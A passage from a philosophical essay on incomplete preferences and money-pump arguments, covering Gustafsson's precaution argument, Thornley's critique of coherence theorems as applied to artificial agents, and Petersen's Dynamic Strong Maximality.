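Doody also rejects the strict principle, but thinks an option that is never worse and probably better should at least be permissible. Suppose the sweetener is $20. The graduate can pay $2.50 for the sweetened gamble, or roll a die that gives her the plain gamble on a one and the sweetened gamble for free on any other number. Rolling is never worse, and it has a five-in-six chance of saving her $2.50. But if she values small sums linearly, paying has the higher expected utility on every utility function, because a sure $17.50 is worth more than a five-in-six chance of $20. This is a harder case for prospectism than Hare's, because she has a reason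 to roll. Francis and Gustafsson reply that Doody's reasons for permitting the roll are equally reasons for preferring it, which would bring back the strict principle.

Their own proposal is to compare the gambles separately on each consideration that matters to the outcomes. Suppose law pays $40,000 more than poetry, and poetry is more fulfilling. Neither gamble is better on fulfilment, because each gives a 50% chance of poetry. The plain gamble pays $39,999 more on heads, and the sweetened gamble pays $40,001 more on tails. Overall, then, the sweetened gamble is better on money, and the plain gamble is better on neither consideration.

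Bales and colleagues had already objected to splitting outcomes up like this. In their example, someone who has lost everything in a fire is offered two boxes. Each gives a 50% chance of a voucher for formal clothes, a 50% chance of a voucher for casual clothes and a 50% chance of a suit, and the right-hand box adds a dollar. The person wants the suit with the casual voucher far more than any other combination, and only the left-hand box can yield both. Evaluating the parts separately still favours the right-hand box, because of the extra dollar.

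The example shows that counting parts separately is a mistake when their value depends on how they are combined. It is not an objection to the sweetened gamble, where the dollar is worth having in either career, or to stochastic dominance, which compares whole outcomes and doesn't recommend the right-hand box.

### The coin-flip argument

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly that the graduate should be indifferent between the plain and swapped gambles. An agent is *coin-flip indifferent* between X and Y if it doesn't care which of two equally likely states yields X and which yields Y. Their first premise is that an agent is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes whenever one is at least as good as the other in every respect the agent cares about. Let J be a job that pays less than poetry and is less fulfilling than law. The graduate is then coin-flip indifferent between L and J,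 and between P and J.

The second premise is the sure-thing principle, that states in which two gambles have the same outcome make no difference to which is preferable. The third is transitivity. Again the three states are equally likely:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | L | P | J |
| X | J | P | L |
| Y | P | J | L |
| Z | P | L | J |

Moving from W to X swaps L and J and leaves state 2 alone, so she is indifferent between W and X. Moving from X to Y swaps J and P, and moving from Y to Z swaps J and L, so she is also indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z. By transitivity, she is indifferent between W and Z. Both yield J in state 3, so by the sure-thing principle she must be indifferent between them when state 3 is set aside. They then differ only by a swap of L and P between two equally likely states, as the plain and swapped gambles do, so she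 must be indifferent between those gambles too. Since the sweetened gamble is better than the swapped one in both states, she must prefer it to the plain one.

One might object that the first premise amounts to stochastic dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reply that it covers only outcomes the agent can compare with one another, where nobody had questioned reasoning from chances alone. One might also object that the graduate could compare law with poetry by asking how much better each is than J. They reply that these two differences need not lie on a single scale.

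Doody reaches the same conclusion with two buttons and two vacation vouchers. Each button determines whether one of the vouchers arrives on heads or on tails. You should be indifferent about pressing either button, because each changes only which side of the coin delivers one good prize. But pressing both turns the swapped gamble into the plain one. Doody concludes that defenders of statewise rules should probably give up transitivity, which may expose them to money pumps. That option isn't available to an agent represented by a set of utility functions, because its preferences are transitive.

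### Negative dominance

*Negative dominance* is a weaker principle than statewise maximality. An agent may prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Preferring the sweetened gamble meets this condition because the graduate prefers L+ to L, even though the two outcomes occur in different states.

Francis and Gustafsson reject this principle too. Suppose a job offers a choice between $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation and a mystery package, which is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the first offer, which is better on average in both respects. But they may be unable to compare that offer with either of the possible packages, in which case their preference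 violates negative dominance.

Lederman shows how hard it is to avoid such violations. Mira values marbles and matchsticks, each linearly, and is risk-neutral. She cannot compare what she has now with the result of trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or with the result of trading two matchsticks for four marbles. In the Hard Game, a fair coin decides which of these trades she makes. On average she gains one marble and one matchstick, but she prefers neither trade to what she has. Should she play?

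The argument that she should uses only independence and the assumption that she treats a gamble over one good alone as equal to its average:

1. She is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks, and the same goes for marbles. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a four-sided die that produces each of those four results with equal chance.
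2. Now improve the die. The face that costs four matchsticks also pays four marbles, and the face that costs four marbles also pays four matchsticks. She prefers this die to what she has.
3. Two faces now pay four marbles, and one of them costs four matchsticks. Together they are as good as gaining four marbles for two matchsticks. The other two faces are as good as gaining four matchsticks for two marbles. By independence, the improved die is as good as the Hard Game.

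Mira must therefore prefer the Hard Game to what she has, which violates negative dominance. Using a set of utility functions leads to the same preference, because if she values a matchstick at *a* and a marble at *b*, the game is worth *a* + *b* more than what she has for any positive *a* and *b*.

Her preference is still puzzling because maximality permits her to refuse both trades if they are offered outright, but requires her to accept if a coin picks the trade. E-admissibility removes this oddity by ruling out keeping what she has when both trades are offered, just as it rules out option h on the bent coin. Lederman finds this implausible because the agent may keep what she has when only one trade is offered.

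Statewise maximality does worse, because it conflicts with Mira's attitude to gambles over a single good even if we don't assume independence. Suppose she can take one of two bets on the same coin toss. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. The first bet is worth nothing to her and the second is worth a marble. Yet she plausibly has a gap between the two bets' results on heads and also between their results on tails, so statewise maximality permits her to take the first.

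Lederman also constructs a theory that keeps both stochastic dominance and negative dominance. It values a gamble at its average only when the agent can rank all the possible prizes. Under this theory, Mira must accept the sweetened option in Hare's puzzle but could decline the Hard Game. The theory gives up independence, and Lederman wants to know why independence should fail for someone who is neutral about risk. The usual argument against independence, from the Allais paradox, doesn't explain this, because it supports only the view that people may be averse to risk, not that they must be. Lederman remains undecided, and regards the puzzle as only weak evidence that rational preferences must be complete.

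## Money pumps against incomplete preferences

An agent with incomplete preferences can end up worse off than it started without acting against any of its preferences. Suppose the graduate has signed for the law job, A. She may swap it for a poet's life, B, and if she does, she may then swap B for A−, the same law job at a dollar less. She prefers A to A−, but she has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−. Her preferences therefore allow both swaps, and if she makes them she ends up with A− when she could have kept A. She knows about both offers in advance, so the loss isn't due to ignorance.

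*Money-Pump Arguments* calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and traces it to Ruth Chang.

### Permitted losses and forced losses

The pump is non-forcing, because her preferences permit each swap but require neither. If she tosses a fair coin whenever she has a preferential gap, she keeps A half the time, becomes a poet (B) a quarter of the time and ends up with A− the remaining quarter. Gustafsson admits that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the exploiter may end up only having traded B for A.

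Cyclic preferences are more dangerous. The professor from 1955 prefers a full professorship to an associate one, the associate post to an assistant one, and the assistant post to the full one. The dean's original scheme catches only someone who doesn't take their own later choices into account. A professor who knows about all three trades and predicts how they would respond to each will take the assistant post and stop there. But the dean can make three offers in a different order, with the first acceptance ending the matter:

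1. Keep the full professorship for a payment of $20.
2. Swap it for the associate post.
3. Swap it for the assistant post.

A professor who refuses all three offers keeps the full professorship for free. But at the third offer the professor would take the assistant post, so the second offer is a choice between the associate post and the assistant post. The professor would take the associate post. The first offer is therefore a choice between the full professorship at a cost of $20 and the associate post, so the professor pays. Foresight doesn't help, because it leads the professor to pay. A longer version of the scheme extracts over a million dollars.

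The graduate's preferences alone do not guarantee that she will lose. She could fill the gaps in her preferences in any consistent way, perhaps by ranking poetry above every version of the law job, and choose accordingly. She would then never act against a preference she has or pay for something she could have kept. An argument that she must lose therefore needs a further premise about how to choose when one has no preference.

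### From permission to precaution

Gustafsson derives that premise from four others. The first is that making both swaps is irrational, because the agent knowingly ends up with a soured version of what she could have kept. A souring can be a loss of anything she cares about, and losing money would not be irrational if she did not care about it.

According to the second premise, the Principle of Rational Decomposition, if a sequence of choices is irrational and the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, then at least one of the choices must be irrational. People can't choose whole sequences at once, so a rule that forbade the pair of swaps without forbidding either one would never require the graduate to act differently at any particular moment.

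According to Decision-Tree Separability, whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. Once the graduate has given up A, it therefore has no bearing on whether her next choice is rational. Only B and A− are left, and she has a preferential gap between them, so taking A− is not irrational. The mistake must have been the first swap. Gustafsson adds that this is also the choice she should regret, because she turned down A, which she prefers to the A− she ended up with.

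The fourth premise, the Principle of Future-Choice Independence, is that the rationality of a choice doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, though it may depend on what the agent *expects* to do. So if the first swap is irrational when the graduate goes on to make the second, it is also irrational when the graduate stops at B and becomes a poet.

Together these premises imply a rule of precaution: an agent must not give up X for a later choice between X− and Y unless it prefers Y to X−. The graduate must therefore refuse the first swap, so she avoids the Single-Souring Money Pump.

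### The Precaution Money Pump

The same rule leaves her open to a money pump when the sequence is longer. Gustafsson needs one more assumption about gaps: if a gap survives a slight souring of one option, it also survives a slight souring of the other. He thinks whatever makes the two options hard to compare should work in both directions. A possible exception is a gap between existing and never having existed, since there seems to be no slightly worse version of never having existed. Gustafsson sets such cases aside because never having existed is not a possible outcome of any decision the agent might face.

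Let A−− be the law job at two dollars less, and B− a poet's life with a dollar less. The graduate has a gap between each version of law and each version of poetry. She now receives up to four offers:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B− | She keeps A |

She works backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4 she has a gap between B− and A, so she might choose either.
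- At offer 3, refusing might leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything she prefers to B. Precaution requires her to accept.
- At offer 2 the choice is therefore between A−− and B, and again she might choose either.
- At offer 1, refusing might leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, and can't lead to anything she prefers to A−. Precaution requires her to accept.

She takes A−, although she could have kept A by refusing all four offers. The pump is forcing if rationality requires precaution. Gustafsson concludes that the gaps in her preferences are irrational, because preferences are irrational if, in some possible situation, they would make an agent pay for what it could have kept.

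Reasoning backwards usually relies on the questionable assumption that someone who has made a mistake will not make another. At offer 1, the graduate predicts what she would do at offer 4, but she might reach offer 4 only by making a mistake, and she may then make another. The three-offer scheme against the professor avoids this problem because the recommended choice always ends the sequence. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, use this feature to defend money pumps that target cyclic preferences. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) also avoid the assumption in their money pump against the ambiguity aversion that people show with Ellsberg's urn.

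The four-offer scheme doesn't have this feature, because the graduate may reasonably refuse offer 2 and go on to offer 3. Gustafsson instead considers how far she could get without making an irrational choice:

- If she could get as far as offer 4, she might then choose B−, so refusing offer 3 was irrational after all.
- If she could get only as far as offer 3, she would accept B there. Either choice at offer 2 would then be reasonable, and the risk of ending up with A−− makes it irrational to refuse offer 1.
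- If she could get only as far as offer 2, refusing that offer must be irrational, so she would accept A−−. But then she should have taken A− at offer 1.

In every case she makes an irrational choice, either by refusing offer 1 or by going further than she was supposed to be able to. The only consistent conclusion is that she must accept offer 1. The structure of this part of the argument seems sound to me, so the dispute is about precaution and the principles behind it.

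### Avoiding a choice one could make well

The obvious objection to precaution is that the graduate can reach offer 4 and keep A. She isn't tempted to take B−, and the choice is entirely hers. Gustafsson argues informally for precaution on the grounds that refusing offer 3 has a possible downside and no possible upside, but this treats her own next choice as a matter of chance. Someone who knows they can't resist cake has a reason to stay out of the bakery because they can predict that they will want the cake, whereas the graduate has no reason to predict that she will want B− more than A.

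The objection is strongest when she knows how she will choose. Suppose she always settles gaps in favour of poetry and is certain that she will continue to do so. If she swaps A for B in the Single-Souring Money Pump, she is then certain to end up with B. Precaution still forbids the swap as irrational, although it would be permissible without the second offer, which she is certain to refuse.

Gustafsson concedes that this is puzzling, but replies that the four premises behind precaution do not concern what the agent expects, so they are no less plausible when she is certain. He thinks the puzzle comes from a related idea, that someone with a settled way of breaking ties would be irrational to depart from it. If that were true, the second swap would be the mistake, and the argument for precaution would fail. But the idea contradicts separability, since B and A− are then the only options left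 and she has no preference between them.

Precaution also makes no difference to an agent whose preferences are complete and transitive. If such an agent doesn't prefer Y to X−, it finds X− at least as good as Y. Since it prefers X to X−, it also prefers X to Y and would keep X anyway. Precaution therefore constrains only agents whose preferences are already in dispute, so how well it works for ordinary expected utility maximisers doesn't support it. The case for it has to come from the premises, and someone who finds the disputed preferences reasonable can treat the Precaution Money Pump as a reason to reject precaution.

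### Whether a sequence can be worse than its steps

Wlodek Rabinowicz challenged the Principle of Rational Decomposition with a case that Gustafsson discusses. Suppose an agent is undecided between two complete rankings. From best to worst, the first is B, A, A−, and the second is A, A−, B. The first ranking supports swapping A for B, and the second supports swapping B for A−. Both rank A above A−, so neither supports making both swaps. On this view, each swap is permissible, but making both is not.

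Gustafsson answers that the agent in this example considers only one swap at a time and should anticipate the second. Rabinowicz then suggests supposing that the agent is wrongly confident that it will stop at B. Gustafsson responds by returning to the point about guidance, that a ban on making both swaps never determines what the agent should do at any given moment.

A ban on making both swaps *could* guide the agent at the second swap, by ruling out that swap once the agent has made the first. Gustafsson anticipates this and observes that the second swap would then be irrational, so Rational Decomposition would still hold. But separability would fail, since the second swap would be irrational only because of an option that is no longer available. One can therefore accept Rational Decomposition and still reject the argument for completeness.

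This also bears on whether merely being permitted to lose is a defect. It would be if the graduate's preferences were the only standard for judging her choices, since they allow her to throw away a dollar. But a further requirement could forbid the losing sequence without requiring her to rank law and poetry. Gustafsson acknowledges that extra requirements that don't conflict with the agent's preferences might block non-forcing pumps, which is one reason he looks for a forcing one.

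### Whether past options are irrelevant

The main argument for separability here appeals to sunk costs. People who sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket commit the sunk-cost fallacy, letting the past override their present preference for leaving. The graduate has no present preference between B and A−, so she overrides no preference if she chooses B because she once turned down A. Separability therefore has to rule out both the sunk-cost fallacy and letting the past settle a choice that present preferences leave open.

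*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the agents in Gustafsson's examples seem to have no memory. This isn't quite right. Under separability, the graduate can remember A, but the memory gives her no reason to choose one way or the other.

Another reply is that A− is two outcomes, depending on whether one could have kept A. Someone might prefer B to A− when she could have kept A, even if she has a preferential gap between B and an ordinary A−. Gustafsson objects that without some limit on how finely we describe outcomes, no choices could violate any requirement, because some description would always make them consistent. He counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it is irrational to care about this one. That is a fair answer to someone who defends cyclic preferences by redescribing the outcomes. It is less effective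 against the graduate, who can use her memory of A to choose between A− and B without caring how she got A−.

Separability is even weaker as a prediction about how agents will behave. In *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay, Elliott Thornley considers whether capable artificial agents will have complete preferences, whether or not rationality requires it. An agent with incomplete preferences could avoid the Single-Souring Money Pump by following a policy like never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Gustafsson's principle concerns which choices are rational, so it can't rule out that agents will follow such a policy. Predicting that artificial agents will be money-pumped requires a second version of separability, on which their *dispositions* won't depend on options they have passed up. Thornley finds this version implausible, and notes that artificial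 agents may be better than humans at remembering past decisions.

### Why transitivity needs completeness first

Much of the case for the other axioms depends on this dispute. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses completeness in its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity. The reason is clearest for transitivity, which a person can violate without having cyclic preferences. Suppose you care only about taste, and you can't tell coffee with one lump of sugar from coffee with two, or two lumps from three, but you can tell one from three and prefer three. Then you are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but you prefer three to one. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump doesn't cover such cases, because it works only against cycles of strict preference.

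One solution is to turn the indifference into a strict preference. Take an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between C and A. Let A− be slightly worse than A, but still better than B by the agent's lights. Since the agent finds C exactly as good as A, it prefers C to A−. It therefore has cyclic preferences, with A− preferred to B, B to C and C to A−, so the scheme used on the professor also works on this agent.

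If the agent has a gap between C and A instead, this step fails, because the gap may persist when A becomes A−. One might try to exploit the agent more directly by letting it choose between A and C and, if it takes C, offering an upgrade to B for a penny and then from B to A for another penny. An agent that foresees these offers knows that accepting the first upgrade will lead it to accept the second, so after taking C it is choosing between C and A minus two pennies. This is the Single-Souring Money Pump again, with C in place of B, and nothing forces the agent to lose.

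Gustafsson had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*. The money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete, but it works if they are merely indeterminate, meaning that it is unsettled which complete ranking the agent has.

### The complete class theorem

Thornley's title refers to a claim that had circulated among writers on AI safety for about fifteen years. The claim is that certain "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, which overlooked completeness and so treated any ranking without cycles as if it ranked everything. Thornley checked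 the theorems people usually cite and found that none supports the claim. Cox's theorem, for example, shows that degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities, and is not about preferences.

The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest. It concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability.

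On the bent coin, option f pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, g pays the reverse, and h pays 1.9 either way. Neither f nor g dominates h, but a fair toss between them does, because its expected payoff is 2 on heads and 2 on tails. Once h is excluded, the undominated policies are f, g and the mixtures of the two, and all of them are tied for best if heads has a probability of 0.5. This probability comes from the requirement to avoid dominated policies, without assuming that the agent has a probability for heads, which is why people find the theorem so impressive.

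But the theorem assumes that every policy has a numerical value in every set of circumstances. If f is worth 4 on heads and h is worth 1.9, they are already ranked on heads. If f led to a career in law on heads and h led to a career in poetry, the graduate would have no such numbers to give. Thornley therefore replies that the theorem presupposes complete and transitive preferences over the outcomes in each set of circumstances, so it can't show that an agent needs them.

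One can try to extend the theorem by treating each of the graduate's utility functions as another set of circumstances. If she can choose among finitely many options and their mixtures, any choice that isn't dominated across all her functions maximises some weighted average of them. Suppose both functions assign 10 to law, while the first assigns 50 to poetry and the second assigns 2. Law maximises the average if the first function gets less than one-sixth of the weight, and poetry does if it gets more. So an expected utility maximiser could make either choice. But we inferred the weights from the choice, so they don't explain it. Another graduate with the same preferences could choose the other career and be no worse off by her own standards.

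### The dispute over the name

In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that all theorems have assumptions, so a result that assumes completeness can still be a coherence theorem. Shah's example was the result about round trips between states of the world. Thornley accepted that it is a theorem, but replied that it rules out only cyclic preferences and doesn't show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Another commenter thought von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem was obviously a coherence theorem, since it shows that agents who meet four intuitive conditions maximise expected utility.

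Shah eventually agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but found that sense odd. Shah argued that authors always leave out some assumptions when they put mathematics into English, and that it is unreasonable to call this an error. Thornley answered that anyone thinking of the complete class theorem could easily have mentioned complete and transitive preferences, and would probably not have cited Cox and Savage as well.

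Thornley and Shah agree about the mathematics. Shah would also grant that completeness is open to doubt, and had earlier made the similar point that no coherence argument shows an agent must have preferences at all. Shah thinks the more important assumption is that AI systems will be goal-directed, which needs its own argument. Thornley has the better case on whether omitting completeness matters. Leaving out an assumption is harmless when everyone would accept it, but an agent with preferential gaps violates completeness.

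## Choice by plan and by memory of past options

The graduate can keep her preferential gaps and still avoid the money pump if she lets the options she has given up limit her later choices. Once she has swapped the law job A for a poet's life B, she only has to refuse A−, the law job at a dollar less. Her situation is a dynamic choice problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes as a series of choices that each seem to serve a person's concerns but together do not. Some solutions require her to remember what she has turned down, and others require her to choose between whole plans.

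### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley's policy is never to choose an option if one has already turned down something one prefers to it. A graduate who follows it and gives up A can't then take A−, so she ends up with A or B, though the policy doesn't determine which.

The policy also undermines the reasoning behind the four-offer Precaution Money Pump, which began at offer 4, where she might choose B− over A. She can only reach offer 4 by refusing B, so the policy rules out B− and she knows she would keep A. It also rules out A−− at offer 2, because by then she has refused A−. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to either A or B. A is better than the A− she would get by accepting, and B is not worse, so a cautious agent will refuse.

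Thornley shows that a policy like this doesn't force an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and it prefers Y to Z. The policy forbids Y only if the agent prefers X to Y, in which case, by transitivity, it also prefers X to Z. But an agent that looked ahead would not have given up X for a choice between two worse options, so this situation never arises.

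The policy protects against losses but doesn't ensure that the graduate takes available gains. Suppose she holds A and can swap it for B, and then swap B for A+. If she keeps A, she gets a dollar less than she could have had. Yet she hasn't turned down A+ earlier, so the policy alone allows her to keep A.

### Staying with what one has

Economists had already studied a simpler rule called status quo maintenance, which says to keep what you have unless you prefer what is on offer. This is Bewley's inertia assumption applied to a series of trades. The graduate who holds A refuses B, so the money pump never starts. If her preferences are transitive, she can't end up with anything worse than what she began with, because every trade she makes is an improvement.

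People tend to hold on to what they have. Behavioural economists usually explain this by letting preferences change with possessions. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) objects that this treats one person with different possessions as several agents, and makes it impossible to judge whether a trade has left the person better off. Mandler instead proposes that preferences stay the same but are incomplete. A graduate who would keep the law job if she had it, and the poet's life if she had that, need not have changed her mind about either.

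Her choices can look irrational to an observer. If she starts with A−, she refuses B, and if she starts with B, she refuses A. Someone who reads each refusal as a weak preference will infer that she finds A− at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A. This ranking is intransitive, because she always chooses A over A−. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argues that intransitive choices can be rational when preferences are incomplete. The graduate's actual preferences are transitive, even though the ranking inferred from her choices is not.

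*Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu, 2021) studies an agent that goes through a list of options, comparing each with its current choice and switching only if it prefers the new one. The order of the list can affect the final choice. From the list A, B, A+, the graduate ends up with A+, but from B, A, A+ she ends up with B. If her preferences are transitive, her final choice is never worse than another option on the list, because any better option would also have been better than whatever she held when it came up.

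That guarantee holds only if every option is offered regardless of her earlier choices. If A+ is offered only to those who have accepted B, a graduate who sticks to the status quo refuses B and never gets the extra dollar.

*Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2007) examines a related requirement, that the chosen option be at least as good as some reference option. With A as the reference, this rules out B as well as A−, since the graduate doesn't find B at least as good as A. Thornley's policy is more permissive because it excludes only worse options. Ruth Chang, the source of the pump, similarly suggested in 2005 that choosing one of several options that are on a par can limit what one may reasonably choose later.

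### Suzumura consistency and strong maximality

Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that if rationality doesn't require completeness, it doesn't require transitivity either, because transitivity can force an agent to compare options it has no basis for comparing. The example is a teacher who knows three students' marks only as ranges:

| Student | Maths | English |
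|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as equal. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked, although transitivity would require ranking Ann above Carol.

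Bradley proposes a weaker condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if, whenever X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, the agent does not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁. Suzumura proved that preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking if and only if they meet this condition. Complete preferences that are Suzumura consistent are transitive.

Without transitivity, maximality can give odd results. In its general form, maximality permits any option to which the agent prefers no alternative. If the teacher has one prize to award, it permits Ann and Carol but excludes Bob, whom the teacher ranks equally with Carol. Bradley's rule of *strong maximality* removes every option that is worse than another, then every option the agent finds exactly as good as one already removed, and so on until no more can be removed. In this example, it leaves only Ann. Bradley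 proves that this procedure always leaves at least one option on a finite menu if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent.

The example is questionable because the teacher may not be indifferent between Bob and Carol. If Bob gained a mark in each subject, the teacher's method would still rank the two equally, and that insensitivity indicates a preferential gap. The graduate's case is unaffected because her preferences are transitive, and for transitive preferences strong maximality permits exactly the same options as maximality.

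### Choosing between plans

Sami Petersen adapted Bradley's rule to series of choices in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under the resulting rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), the agent picks a plan that is acceptable by its present preferences and that no other plan strictly dominated at an earlier point.

At the start of the pump, the graduate has three plans, which end in A, B and A−. She prefers A to A−, so DSM excludes the third plan and permits the other two. Suppose she follows the plan that ends in B. At the second offer, B and A− are both acceptable if she considers only her preferences between the remaining options. But DSM still excludes A−, because the plan that ends in it was worse than the plan of keeping A, which was available at the start. She can therefore end up with A or B, but never with A−.

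DSM also prevents the missed gain. When the second offer is A+ instead of A−, the plan of keeping A is worse than the plan of making both swaps, so she must accept B and may then keep it or swap it for A+. In the Precaution Money Pump, she can end up only with A or B, since each of the other three results is a soured version of one of these. DSM never requires her to act against a preference, because it uses earlier plans only to narrow down the options that her present preferences already permit.

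### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent that chooses between plans also needs a view about whether it will carry them out. Decision theorists distinguish three approaches:

- A *naive* agent picks the best plan now available and takes the first step, without asking whether it will later abandon the plan.
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices, working backwards from the end, and considers only plans that it would actually carry out.
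- A *resolute* agent picks a plan and sticks to it, even if it later prefers to do something else.

In the money pump against Γ-maximin, the agent can pay to exchange h for a toss between f and g, and will then want to pay again to get h back. The naive agent makes both payments, the sophisticated agent keeps h, and the resolute agent pays for the toss and keeps whichever bet it gets.

Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never even happens to accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. An opportunistic agent is therefore also unexploitable. For agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences, Petersen reaches these results:

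| Approach | Rule | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Strong maximality | Certainty | Unexploitable |
| Naive | DSM | Certainty | Opportunistic |
| Naive | DSM | Uncertainty, with probabilities that don't depend on later plans | Opportunistic |
| Sophisticated | Strong maximality | Certainty | Opportunism not guaranteed |
| Sophisticated | DSM | Certainty or uncertainty | Opportunistic |
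| Resolute | Any of these | Certainty or uncertainty | Opportunistic by construction |

A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the last. It is unexploitable because a forcing money pump would have to take it around a cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one, and Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles. This doesn't contradict Gustafsson, whose Precaution Money Pump is forcing only if rationality requires precaution.

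The naive agent with DSM does better. Under certainty, it can reach exactly the results that strong maximality would permit if all results were on one menu. Any plan it finds acceptable now will still be acceptable later, and it never comes to accept a continuation it would earlier have rejected.

Under uncertainty, the proof for naive agents requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This condition fails if, for example, a predictor decides whether to put money in a transparent box by forecasting what the agent will do on seeing the money. The limitation comes from naive choice, so it also applies to naive agents with complete preferences, and sophisticated choice removes it.

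Sophistication has its own difficulty, since an agent can't predict which option it will later choose when it finds the options equal or can't compare them. Rabinowicz proposes splitting the problem into several versions, each of which assumes a different later choice. The agent solves every version and picks the solution it likes best.

Petersen found that this isn't enough if the agent uses ordinary strong maximality, for two reasons. First, strong maximality violates Set Expansion, the condition that if two options are both acceptable on a small menu, adding options can't make only one of them unacceptable. Second, an agent working backwards compares only the few options that survive at each point.

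A variant of the teacher's problem shows what can go wrong. In maths, Ann is clearly ahead of Bob, and Bob is clearly ahead of Carol. In English, Carol is clearly ahead of Ann, while Bob's range overlaps both of theirs. The teacher prefers Ann to Bob and Bob to Carol, but has a preferential gap between Ann and Carol because each is clearly better at one subject. These preferences are Suzumura consistent but not transitive.

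The teacher must first decide whether to give the prize to Carol and, if not, choose between Ann and Bob. Working backwards, the teacher predicts choosing Ann over Bob, so the first decision is effectively between Carol and Ann, and strong maximality permits either. If Carol wins, the teacher has passed over Bob despite preferring him to Carol. DSM prevents this because it compares Carol with every plan available at the start, including giving the prize to Bob.

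These theorems assume that there are finitely many plans, that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, and that it has a precise probability for every event. They therefore cover the graduate's gaps, which come from her values, but not the gaps of an agent that is unsure about the bias of a coin.

They also assume that the agent knows which choices it may face. If the graduate thinks accepting B would be final, she may keep A and learn too late that she could have had A+. Petersen points out that an agent with complete preferences can make the same mistake if it is indifferent between A and B. Petersen lists a paper on the same subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

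### The cost of letting the past matter

Two graduates with the same beliefs and preferences might each face a choice between B and A−, where one has given up A and the other never had that option. Under DSM, the first must choose B, while the second may choose either. They differ only in whether they once had an option that is now unavailable to both, so DSM violates Gustafsson's separability principle, as does Thornley's policy. Someone who knew everything about the first graduate except her history could not predict her choice.

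She also needs a memory, unlike an agent that judges only the options in front of it. If her preferences are transitive, she only has to remember the best version of law and the best version of poetry she has turned down, because any option worse than something she turned down is also worse than one of these two. She wouldn't need even this memory if she adopted one complete ranking in advance and always chose by it, but then she would no longer behave like someone with gaps in her preferences. The problem of trammelling is whether DSM gradually leads to the same result. Petersen proves some limits on trammelling.

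Planning is also harder when choices depend on the past. Dynamic programming, a standard way of solving large decision trees, starts at the end and solves each branch on its own. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) notes that a resolute agent's choice within a branch can depend on what lies outside it, so dynamic programming is at best an auxiliary tool.

The past does seem to matter in some ordinary cases. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses one from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has a single treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. At first she doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing. Once the coin has landed in Abigail's favour, she prefers to give Abigail the treat. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Benjamin the treat after he has lost the toss is a different outcome from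 giving it to him after he has won. The graduate can't appeal to a difference like this, because she doesn't care how she came to have A−.

### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson distinguishes six ways of being resolute and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments. The most direct is to follow the plan even when the agent prefers not to. But an outcome already includes everything the agent cares about, so an agent that prefers to deviate, all things considered, has no reason left to follow the plan.

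The agent could instead change its preferences to suit the plan. Gustafsson thinks this concedes the argument, because if an agent must replace its preferences to avoid exploitation, something was wrong with them. The agent could also make itself unable to deviate from the plan, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. But the original problem didn't include that option, and an exploiter could make it expensive.

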